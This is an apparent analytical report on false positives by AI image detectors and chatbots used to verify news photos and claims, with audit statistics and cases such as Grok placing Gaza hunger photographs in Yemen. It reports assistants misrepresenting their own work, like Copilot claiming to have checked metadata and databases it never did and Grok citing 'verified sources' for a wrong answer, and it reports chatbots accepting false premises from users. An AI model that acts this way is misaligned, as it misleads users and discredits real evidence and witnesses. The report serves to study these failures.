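| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (4–48%) | 1 of 15 (0–32%) |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (0–32%) | 0 of 15 (0–22%) |
| Hive | 0 of 15 (0–22%) | 4 of 15 (8–55%) or 6 of 15 (16–68%) |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 (0–22%) | 10 of 15 (38–88%) |

Hive has two entries because the published figures don't agree. Blachez and colleagues write that Hive caught nine of the 15 heavily edited images, which is 60%, but also that it caught 73.33%, which would be eleven. On either count, Hive did better than Sightengine and worse than the other three tools.

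Ten of the 75 verdicts on real images were wrong, for the audit's headline error rate of 13.3%. ScamAI made six of the ten errors, and the other four tools together had an error rate of 6.7%.

The two tools that never flagged a real image also missed the most heavily edited ones, which is what a high threshold would produce. But AI or Not made only one error in 30 on these two sets, so the tools differ in more than their thresholds.

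### What 15 photographs can establish

A perfect score on 15 photographs is weak evidence. A tool that wrongly flags 10% of war photographs would still clear 15 in a row about 21% of the time (0.9^15). The upper end of the interval for zero errors is the rate U at which a clean run would have only a 2.5% chance:

**(1 − U)^15 = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/15) ≈ 22%**

Suppose 2% of the images people check are fake and Hive catches 73% of them. At the bottom of the interval, where the false-positive rate is zero, every image it flags is fake. At the top, where the rate is 22%, about 94% of the images it flags are real. The audit's results are consistent with both rates. Bringing the top of the interval down to 1% would require testing a tool on about 370 real photographs without a false positive.

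Some comparisons between tools are more reliable, because all five judged the same pictures. ScamAI and Hive disagreed on six real photographs, and ScamAI was wrong on all six. If the two were equally prone to error, a split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. ScamAI is therefore probably worse than Hive and Sightengine on photographs like these, though five tools make ten possible pairs, and one of them could differ this much by chance. ZeroGPT made three errors and Hive made none, a difference that would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

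The intervals also assume a random sample, but the auditors chose the 15 images from one war and mostly from professional publishers. The tools could make more errors on copies of the same photographs that have passed through several messaging groups.

### Five tools, one photograph

The five tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. Hive and Sightengine cleared all 15 real photographs, but the counts imply that between six and ten of these were flagged by at least one of the other three tools. Someone who wanted to discredit these photographs could therefore have found a "fake" verdict for at least 40% of them by trying all five tools. If five detectors were independent and each had a false-positive rate of 5%, at least one would flag about 23% of real photographs, well below the rate found here.

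The remaining 25 to 29 disagreements concerned the 30 edited images. Some arose because the makers define "AI-generated" differently. For four of the five tools, a verdict of "AI-generated" gave almost no indication of whether an edited image still showed what had happened. Sightengine flagged four of the lightly edited images and five of the heavily edited ones, whose meaning had changed. AI or Not flagged 13 and 15, ZeroGPT 12 and 14, and ScamAI 14 and 12. Only Hive showed a sizeable gap, flagging four lightly edited images and nine or eleven heavily edited ones.

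AI or Not's good result depends on excluding retouched news photographs. If these count as authentic, AI or Not wrongly flagged 14 of 30 authentic pictures, ZeroGPT flagged 15 and ScamAI flagged 20, while Hive and Sightengine flagged four each.

### Larger and harder tests

Three other tests of commercial tools allow the two errors to be separated, and together they cover several of the same products.

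For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 real images of the kind people offer as proof: notices, receipts, certificates, chat screenshots and news pages. They also included 600 fakes, all made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Hive flagged 0.9% of the real images, Sightengine 5.6% and AI or Not 6.7%. The 450 images give much tighter intervals than NewsGuard's 15 photographs, at roughly 0.2–2.3% for Hive and 4–8% for Sightengine. A tool with a 5.6% error rate would have a 42% chance of clearing all 15 photographs, so Sightengine's clean record in NewsGuard's test is compatible with its 25 errors in this one.

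*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested detection tools on 21 real photographs and 79 fakes. Hive, Sightengine and TruthScan flagged none of the real photographs as fake, but each missed between 65% and 75% of the fakes. Reality Defender flagged two real photographs and missed 16% of the fakes. Neural Defend flagged three and missed one fake. The design made it easier to avoid flagging real photographs than to catch fakes, because the researchers hand-picked difficult fakes, including face swaps on genuine selfies and small AI edits made on a phone, while the real photographs were mostly ordinary selfies, portraits and casual scenes. Hive's ROC-AUC was 0.90, but it scored most of the fakes below 0.5.

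The test that most closely matches what people submit to these tools comes from Purdue University. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political media that had circulated online since 2018. The database includes authentic pictures and videos that people had called fake, which benchmarks lack.

The researchers publish each tool's accuracy and "false acceptance rate" but not its false-positive rate, which can be worked out from their figures. One AI model in their test called everything fake. It scored 86.21% on the 232 images, so 200 of them were fake. Its false acceptance rate was zero, so the term must mean accepting a fake as real. AI or Not made 25 errors on the images. Its false acceptance rate of 12% accounts for 24 of them, so the remaining error was a real image wrongly flagged as fake.

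The results for videos were very different. AI or Not made 43 errors, missing 24 fakes and calling 19 of only 32 real videos fake. Hive made 96 errors, missing 93 fakes but calling only three real videos fake. Lin and colleagues' numbers show that Hive tended to accept fake videos as real, but they interpret its 66% false acceptance rate as a strong tendency to call real videos fake. A reader who relied on that interpretation would distrust the wrong tool.

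The next table collects the test results. In each cell, the first figure is the share of real items flagged as fake, and the second is the share of fakes missed.

| Test | Material | Hive | Sightengine | AI or Not | Reality Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blachez and colleagues | War photographs, heavy edits | 0% / 27% or 40% | 0% / 67% | 7% / 0% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Documents and screenshots | 1% / 25% | 6% / 45% | 7% / 46% | – |
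| Deshmukh and colleagues | Portraits, hard fakes | 0% / 70% | 0% / 75% | – | 10% / 16% |
| Lin and colleagues | Political images | 3% / 19% | – | 3% / 12% | 13% / 6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Political videos | 9% / 66% | – | 59% / 17% | – |

On unedited still images, these four tools flagged between 0% and 13% of the real ones and usually missed a larger share of the fakes. Hive was the most consistent, with few false positives and many missed fakes in every row. AI or Not flagged 59% of the 32 real videos it was tested on. The interval is roughly 40–76%, and even the lower end is far above the rate at which any of these tools flagged real still images. No other audit here repeats the video test.

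Errors in the Purdue labels could also make the calculated false-positive rates too low. Ten hired annotators first judged every item by eye, without searching online. Experts then consulted fact-checks, but only for items that fewer than eight annotators had called fake. An authentic picture that at least eight annotators called fake would therefore have stayed in the set as a fake, and a tool that flagged it would have been marked correct. Vendors also update their models often, and the tests used different versions and price tiers, so small differences between rows mean little.

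The New York Times reached a similar result in February 2026, according to a second-hand account in Gavilan's *This Is Why We Still Can't Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*. The newspaper tried more than a dozen detectors and chatbots and found them better at confirming real images than at catching fakes. Nearly all of them failed to catch a generated picture of a seaside port, and some cast doubt on or flagged a real photograph from the Israel–Hamas war. Gavilan's account supports the general finding but gives no counts to show how large the difference was.

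Detection tools have missed partly edited images in other tests too. In *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?*, a 2025 paper, Hive detected 55 of 100 edited pictures and gave some of the others a near-zero likelihood of AI.

Forensic viewers such as FotoForensics and Forensically display irregularities in a file and leave the user to interpret them. In a comparison of six public tools summarised by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, the forensic tools caught most fakes but often misjudged authentic images as fake. The AI classifiers correctly identified most authentic images but missed more fakes.

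People did better than every tool in that comparison, but they don't always. Yang and colleagues asked 20 university students to judge 200 of their document images. The students were wrong in 36% of their individual verdicts on real images, about 40 times Hive's rate on the full set, and they missed 40% of the fakes. A majority vote among five students still flagged 27% of the real images as fake. Replacing a detector with an untrained person could produce many more false accusations, at least for documents.

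### Advertised accuracy and the vendors' explanations

The companies advertise much better results than most of these audits found. AI or Not claims 98.9% accuracy, based on its own test on a public academic dataset. ScamAI claims "95.3% detection accuracy" but notes that results vary by type of media and attack. Sightengine says it has the highest accuracy and cites a university study, and Hive cites a 2024 study in which it beat competitors and human experts. ZeroGPT gives no figure for images.

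On NewsGuard's real and heavily edited images combined, AI or Not was right 29 times out of 30, which fits its claim. ScamAI was right 21 times out of 30 (interval 51–85%), so its claimed 95.3% is very unlikely to be its overall accuracy on these images. If the company means the share of fakes it catches, its result of 12 out of 15 is just about compatible with the claim, but the 95.3% would then exclude errors on real photographs.

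A company can report a perfect detection rate and a substantial false-positive rate from the same test. In a May 2026 press release, AI or Not said its tool had detected 100% of the deepfake X-rays in a set published by researchers at Mount Sinai. The tool had also flagged 7.8% of the authentic X-rays as fake, or about one in 13.

Independent tests with more varied material tend to produce lower accuracy figures. None of the commercial models in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a benchmark of media that circulated in 2024, reached 90%. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim over 98% or 99% accuracy, but four of the tools they tried scored below 65% on images. Those low scores came largely from missed fakes, because 86% of the test set was fake. Some of the misses are arguable, because the researchers counted memes, cartoons and ordinary Photoshop edits as fake.

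Old accuracy figures also deserve less trust because detectors go out of date. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfake detection, told Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that this happens when their training data lacks new types of media. The same article quotes Hive's promise of "human-level accuracy", but the students' results suggest that this is a low standard.

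When NewsGuard asked about the false positives, three companies attributed them to the images, and Hive did not reply. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that the company could tune its models for particular uses. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, pointed to low image quality. Rawad Baroud of ZeroGPT cited resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that news images from conflict zones often have several of these features.

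These explanations are consistent with much of the laboratory evidence on blur and compression, but nobody has shown that they explain these ten errors. Blachez and colleagues don't report the resolution of the images or test sharper copies.

Poor image quality is clearly not the only thing that can make a real photograph look synthetic to a detector. In 2023 the investigative group Bellingcat tested AI or Not on 100 Midjourney images and a varied set of real pictures. According to Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not*, the tool caught every fake and cleared all 20 photographs taken by one of the group's contributors. But it flagged six of 20 photographs by entrants in photography competitions, and those six were winners or honourable mentions in a Canadian Geographic contest. The competition pictures were generally sharp and detailed, with high resolution and striking colours. The research detectors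 in REALIS likewise flagged attractive pictures more often than plain ones. When Bellingcat compressed some of the images, the tool passed seven of ten fakes as real but flagged none of seven real photographs. The product has changed since 2023, so this test can't settle what went wrong in 2026.

### Labels that come from metadata and watermarks

A platform can mislabel an authentic photograph as AI-generated without analysing its pixels. Meta's original "Made with AI" label relied on metadata, and photographers complained that it appeared even on ordinary shots. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, said Instagram had practically forced the label on him for pictures he hadn't edited with AI. He suspected a change in how Adobe's software saved JPEG files, according to heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*. Meta apparently removed the label from his pictures. Many plainly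 AI-generated pictures carried no label because nothing in their metadata identified them. A better image classifier would not have corrected the faulty metadata or supplied what was missing.

Watermark checks should produce fewer false accusations, because a photograph that no AI tool has touched should not contain a watermark. On 7 October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone can upload an image or video and check it for one. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) notes that the site recognises only media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Novak also asked Gemini about an entirely AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the McDonald's mascot. Gemini replied that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men.

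## Tests of chatbots asked whether something is real

In February 2026 the fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims it was checking. Just before publishing an article, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. Full Fact asked again after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers. In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Each listed error concerns one claim but can involve several models.

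| What the assistant did | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Called fabricated, edited or staged material real | 16 | 3 |
| Gave real footage or a real picture the wrong place, date or event | 10 | 1 |
| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 | 1 |
| Got a written claim or a document wrong | 6 | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. It made this error before Full Fact published its article and again afterwards. The footage was circulating with a false caption, so a user who believed Gemini would have been right to distrust the post but would have wrongly thought the fire was fake.

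In two of the written errors, Grok also denied something true. It denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, and it later said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. In most of the ten entries where an assistant misplaced something, it seems to have repeated a false caption. For example, three models said that video of a gas explosion in Russia showed a fire in Belfast. However, two assistants dismissed new footage of the Glasgow fire as old.

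Assistants often corrected their mistakes after a fact check was published. Every assistant that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window, for example, then gave the right answer. But two Gemini models went on calling an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission real.

### Why the list contains so few false accusations

Full Fact asked only about claims it had already chosen to check, and fact-checkers mostly choose false ones. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that 8% of 115,952 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". People on X ask about a very different mix of claims. In a sample of requests from January and February 2026, Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict.

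Suppose an assistant wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones. If 80 of 1,000 claims are true, as in the fact-checkers' mix, it would reject 8 true claims and accept 92 false ones. If half of 1,000 posts are true, it would make 50 errors of each kind. Full Fact's count of 19 accepted fakes and two accusations of AI generation is therefore close to what equal error rates could produce.

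The comparison is rough because an assistant can still call a real clip AI-generated when the clip has a false caption. At least 11 of the items in the list from before publication were real footage or pictures. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked or how many correct answers it received, so nobody can calculate either error rate from the list.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Because the test included no true claims, it doesn't measure how often chatbots wrongly reject them, and a chatbot that rejected every claim would have got a perfect score.

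OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI pointed out that the charity had used the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, and that this differs from the consumer version of ChatGPT. It also said the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

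OpenAI's point about links is serious because a model that receives only a link may never process the picture. Its answer then depends on what it can find written about the post. Google's objection is weaker because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which called the market fire AI-generated, belonged to the company's newest generation at the time. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were online and Gemini could find them.

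An assistant can perform better when tested through an API than in the product the public uses. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of 1.67 million fact-checking requests on X, compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. The Grok bot on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

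### Ten authentic press photographs

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten news photographs by agency photojournalists, all of them real. The researchers asked the chatbots whether each photograph was real, who took it, and where and when, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*.

Each of the seven chatbots called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which the company marketed as good at visual reasoning, did so for six. Chatbots therefore made this error in at least 12 of the 70 pairings of a chatbot and a photograph (17%). This is not quite an error rate per question, because the researchers tried some photographs more than once. A chatbot sometimes called the downloaded file AI-generated and a screenshot of the same picture real, or the reverse.

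Ten photographs are too few to rank the chatbots closely. The 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88% for six errors in ten, and below 1% to 45% for one error in ten. Still, even the lower end of the interval for o4-mini-high is above the 0–13% of real still images that the main commercial detectors flagged in audits. The photographs were also easy to check, since reputable outlets had published them widely and a reverse image search would have found them.

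Because the test included no fakes, it can't show whether o4-mini-high was worse at telling real pictures from fake ones or more likely to call any picture fake.

The chatbots did even worse at tracing the photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5, which the researchers added after its release in August 2025, did best, succeeding slightly more than a quarter of the time.

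### The same question, different answers

DFRLab's study of Grok during the 2025 Israel–Iran war covers far more replies, but the case the researchers counted most closely was a fake. They collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June and used GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of these concerned misinformation and verification.

One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Before a community note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% placed the damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Some replies claimed that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

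These figures measure missed fakes and can't be turned into a rate of false accusations. But inconsistent answers are a problem for real footage too. If an assistant wrongly rejected a genuine video in 10% of its replies, and the replies were independent, someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one rejection they could screenshot. A test that asks about each picture only once would usually miss the error.

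Grok also abstained consistently on a viral post's claim that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, had secretly been working for Israel and had found safety there. In more than 170 replies, Grok said that it could not verify this.

### True claims in words

Most people who ask Grok to check a post want to know whether a statement is true. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the answered requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic. Tests on written claims are also larger than tests on images and video, and some include enough true claims to show how often assistants wrongly reject them.

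Wack and Warren compared a sample of Grok's verdicts with those of Perplexity, another assistant that searches the web. When Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was always right, about one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts wrongly rejected an accurate post. On the same assumption, given its overall mix of "true" and "false" verdicts, Grok would have rejected about 18% of accurate posts and accepted about 17% of inaccurate ones.

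This comparison comes closest to giving both error rates for an assistant in everyday use, and the two are almost equal. However, Perplexity, the reference, can be wrong. In *@Grok Is This True?*, the two assistants gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. If they share sources, they may also share mistakes, which comparing them can't reveal.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a much more lopsided result. It used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading claims were, and compared the scores with verdicts from PolitiFact, the American fact-checking site, on 1,958 false or mostly false claims and 201 true or mostly true ones. With the threshold at 0.86, the model flagged 92% of the false group and 48% of the true group. At 0.742, the reported figures were 91% and 34%. Lowering the threshold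 should flag more claims of both kinds, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent and the exact rates deserve little weight. In both sets, the model treated at least a third of the true claims as misleading.

The scores help to explain this. True and mostly true claims averaged 0.727, compared with 0.914 for false and mostly false ones. PolitiFact picks claims that sound doubtful, so a model that responds to how a claim sounds will rate the true ones as doubtful too.

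*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 older models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. It scored them by macro F1, which averages a model's performance over the six verdicts from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so the rarer true claims count as much as the false ones. Without outside evidence, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o, but the Gemini models tested with search did worse than they did without it.

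Scores rose to as much as 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was among the six supplied 98% of the time, so a model could do well by copying the verdict. The test therefore doesn't prove their conclusion that access to good evidence is the main obstacle.

### How a real picture becomes a fake or an old one

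A reverse image search compares the picture itself with a database. Most of the chatbots the Tow Center tested described the picture in words instead and searched for that description, which can fit many photographs. In one CJR example, the picture showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco. OpenAI's o4-mini-high identified it as a kitchen in Ukraine, because a picture of a shelled house in Kharkiv matched the same description.

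A minor detail can also mislead the search. Grok misidentified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia as Venice because somebody in it wore a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. Descriptions of bombed streets differ little from city to city, and ASL19 found that during the 2026 Iran war Grok identified footage of an earlier Israeli strike on Gaza as recent footage from Tehran.

A chatbot can call a real image fake because a search failed to find it. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, saying that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets. That inference would be reasonable if the search had worked, since a striking press photograph normally has many copies online. The less reliable the search, the more often this reasoning will lead a chatbot to call real pictures fake. It would be especially unfair to witnesses who filmed their own video,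 since there may be no earlier copies to find.

Users often can't tell whether the assistant checked anything. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have read the metadata of an uploaded screenshot that had none, and to have searched three image databases and US copyright records. It concluded that a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

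When an assistant searches the web, its answer can be only as reliable as the text it finds. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model was asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London. It correctly said there were no such reports, but then added false stories about King Charles and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Because assistants depend on what they find online, they often corrected themselves once Full Fact had published its fact checks.

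An assistant can also go wrong by relying on accurate sources about something slightly different. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account by two of the researchers, 38.8% of the errors came from finding nothing relevant enough and 32.7% from using a related source with different facts. Asked in Hindi about India's share of the world's merchant mariners, one model gave 10% from an English-language industry site instead of the BBC's 7%. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. An assistant that checks a true local report against foreign coverage in this way could wrongly conclude that the report is false.

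**Agreeing with the questioner.** Suzgun and colleagues also inserted small falsehoods into questions about US and Canadian news. Four leading chatbots answered 88–96% of the ordinary questions correctly. When the question contained a falsehood, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the falsehood 64% of the time. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, reports that 57% of models' explanations changed to fit a reworded claim.

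A question such as "Why did they fake this video?" also contains a premise and might prompt more false accusations, but neither Suzgun and colleagues nor the Tow Center tested this with real pictures. Assistants also don't always accept what users tell them. When a user told Grok that Charlie Kirk had been shot in the neck, Grok called the video a meme edit, and it did so again when another user objected, according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*.

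### Denying events later than the training data

Unless it searches the web, a language model has no record of events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A true report of a surprising later event can therefore look like a hoax. One of the Tow Center's photographs showed Pope Leo XIV in May 2025. Most of the chatbots named one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and so got the date wrong too.

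Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, WIRED magazine asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's answer: "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

The knowledge cutoff, September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT, can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question two days later, on 5 January. Searching takes time and money, so an automated system decides which questions require it, and CJR argues that this system failed. The repeat test alone is inconclusive because there was more coverage to find by then. But Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, reports that Claude and Google's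 assistant had not made the error in WIRED's test, which suggests that an assistant could already have found the news by searching. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it.

Perplexity made a similar error the day after Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. Its X account replied to a post by saying "Charlie Kirk is still alive", according to NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database. Grok's denial that Mamdani was mayor of New York may be the same kind of error, since he took office only in January 2026, but Full Fact doesn't give a cause.

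None of these studies measures how often assistants flatly deny a recent event. The closest figures come from Suzgun and colleagues, who switched off web search in part of their test. Accuracy on same-day news fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, on questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. The errors were wrong choices about details such as a date or a number, and few of them may have been denials, but they show how much less accurate an assistant is when it doesn't search. It may not warn the user either. In *CANDY*, models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

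### Whether newer models do better

Newer models generally make fewer errors, but there is little evidence on how often they call real content fake. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested assistants on AI-generated faces and found that GPT-5.2 classified 78.8% of single images correctly. In a separate check of the models' explanations, it scored 93.8%, against 58.3% for the older GPT-4o. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many real faces a model called fake. In TextFake, three chatbot models from the same period seldom called real images fake, but those images were clean, and the models might make more errors on forwarded copies.

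Full Fact's list shows a similar pattern for Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in seven of the 33 entries from before publication, Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten and Gemini 2.5 Flash in eleven. These counts are only a rough guide, because Full Fact doesn't say that every model received every question. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, was the only one that called real footage AI-generated, so a model that makes fewer errors overall doesn't necessarily make fewer false accusations.

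Giving an assistant a genuine picture for comparison may not help. *Beyond Generation* found that Gemini 2.5's accuracy dropped by 17.1%, to below the 50% expected from guessing, when the model was shown a real photograph next to a generated one.

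## Cases in which a tool called real evidence fake

In the summer of 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of an emaciated child on X, to rebut Benjamin Netanyahu's claim that there was no starvation in Gaza. A user asked Grok what year the pictures were from. Grok answered that they came from a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016 and "do not depict current events in Gaza". DW found that users had flooded the replies to Sanders with this answer. The Yemen claim also reached Facebook. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025), a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, traced it to Grok. The Associated Press (AP) had the pictures in its library. Jehad Alshrafi had taken them in Gaza City in July 2025, and they show two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful.

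The false claim began with Grok's answer to the user's open question, so it could mislead people who had no wish to deny anything. In other cases a rumour or a denial came first, and people then found a tool whose output supported it, which gave existing deniers something to cite.

| Evidence | Tool and verdict | Role of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Confession video, Myanmar, 2021 | Deepware: about 90% likely to be a deepfake | Backed an existing suspicion |
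| Photograph of a burnt body, Israel, October 2023 | AI or Not: AI-made | Apparently started the claim about this picture, though distrust came first |
| Hunger photographs, Gaza, 2025 | Grok: old, from Yemen or Iraq | Started the claim |
| US strike on a boat, September 2025 | Gemini: "highly likely" AI-made | A minister's stated proof; unclear which came first |
| Photograph of the Glasgow fire, March 2026 | Grok: AI-made | Started the claim |
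| Video of the Glasgow fire, March 2026 | Grok: from Tel Aviv | Backed a false caption |
| Netanyahu in a café, March 2026 | Hive: 96.9% likely AI-made; Grok: AI-made | Backed an existing rumour |

### False claims that began with a chatbot

Grok misidentified another AP photograph from Gaza, of a girl begging for food, as a picture of a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group near Sinjar mountain in Iraq on 10 August 2014. Many X users repeated this and dismissed the picture as a lie. DW used a reverse image search to trace it to the AP photographer Abdel Kareem Hana, who took it at a community kitchen in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. It was one of a set of 11, and AP had also published a view of the same girl from another angle.

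Other people said AI had made the picture. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, the Spanish broadcaster RTVE had to refute that claim as well as claims that the picture was old material from Iraq or Syria. These accusations contradict each other, since a picture generated by AI can't also be a photograph from 2014, but someone who wants to ignore the picture can use either one as a reason.

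People accused the French deputy Aymeric Caron of disinformation for posting AFP's photograph of a starving girl, Mariam Dawwas. Grok had identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old from Yemen. When users objected, it replied that it based its answers "on verified sources". Orsini and Mahieddine report that Grok eventually admitted the mistake, then gave the Yemen answer again the next day. Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, which is trained partly on AFP articles, also placed the girl in Yemen. AFP could easily confirm her identity because its photographer Omar al-Qattaa had taken the picture and her mother had spoken to the agency. Readers also accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation after Grok said another of al-Qattaa's photographs was taken in Yemen in 2016.

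Grok's correction applied to a single reply, so people who asked later could still get the wrong answer. A newspaper, by contrast, can attach a correction to the article that contained the error.

Grok supplied the Yemen and Iraq stories, but some people wanted to discount the photographs anyway. Israeli officials were already denying starvation in Gaza. The Belgian broadcaster VRT, whose findings appear in the same Eurovision round-up, found pro-Israel influencers arguing that the pictures were outdated and that illness explained why the children were so thin. The illness argument didn't depend on a chatbot, and it had some basis in Yazan's case, since he reportedly had a genetic disease as well as malnutrition. Without Grok, some of the people who cited Yemen would probably have cited illness instead, though nobody has measured how many.

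In the Glasgow case, Grok introduced one false claim and repeated another. A user asked it whether the photograph was real, and Full Fact mentions no earlier claim that AI had made it. The video, however, was already circulating with a caption that placed the firefighters in Tel Aviv, and Grok repeated this. Full Fact matched the clip to footage from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. Grok later apologised for misidentifying the video.

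A wrong location removes evidence of one event and creates false evidence of another. In this case, people in Glasgow lost a record of their fire, and people following events in Tel Aviv saw false evidence of a fire there.

### Verdicts that backed an existing rumour

Netanyahu's café video appeared on 15 March 2026, after the rumour of his death had been building for nearly a week. PolitiFact's *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) starts its timeline with claims on 9 March that an Iranian missile had killed his brother. On 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and a video with signs of AI generation showed him lying on rubble. On 12 March he gave a filmed press briefing, and social media users shared a still frame in which he seemed to have six fingers.

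Fact-checkers quickly showed that the sixth finger was an illusion caused by the bulge of Netanyahu's palm. Grok still called the briefing AI-generated in answers to X users, citing the sixth finger as evidence, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. In the café video, Netanyahu held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Grok called that video AI-generated too, NDTV reported, and users circulated the Hive score. Some anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts claimed that the score proved he was dead, though even a fake video would not prove that.

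GetReal Security, the detection company that Hany Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound, but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, so forensic analysis alone didn't settle the dispute. The match between the café's interior and older footage was more persuasive. Sceptics had claimed that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but the Northwestern researchers read the date as 2026. Blachez and colleagues think that a filter or light edit slightly blurred the background and so misled Hive. That is plausible because blur strongly affects some research detectors, but Hive didn't respond to their questions.

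These corrections didn't convince everyone. Netanyahu posted another video on 16 March, and some users said a ring vanished from his finger partway through. The next day he appeared with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and held up his hands again.

Hive's score may have kept doubters from accepting the café video, but the rumour that Netanyahu had died had already reached a huge audience. On 13 March, two days before the video appeared, a post presented a television interview in which an aide called away the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as a sign of Netanyahu's death. The post drew 8.3 million views. Tuquero cites the monitoring company Rolli IQ, which found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That total can't isolate the score's effect because it covers days before and after the video, and it may include posts denying the rumour.

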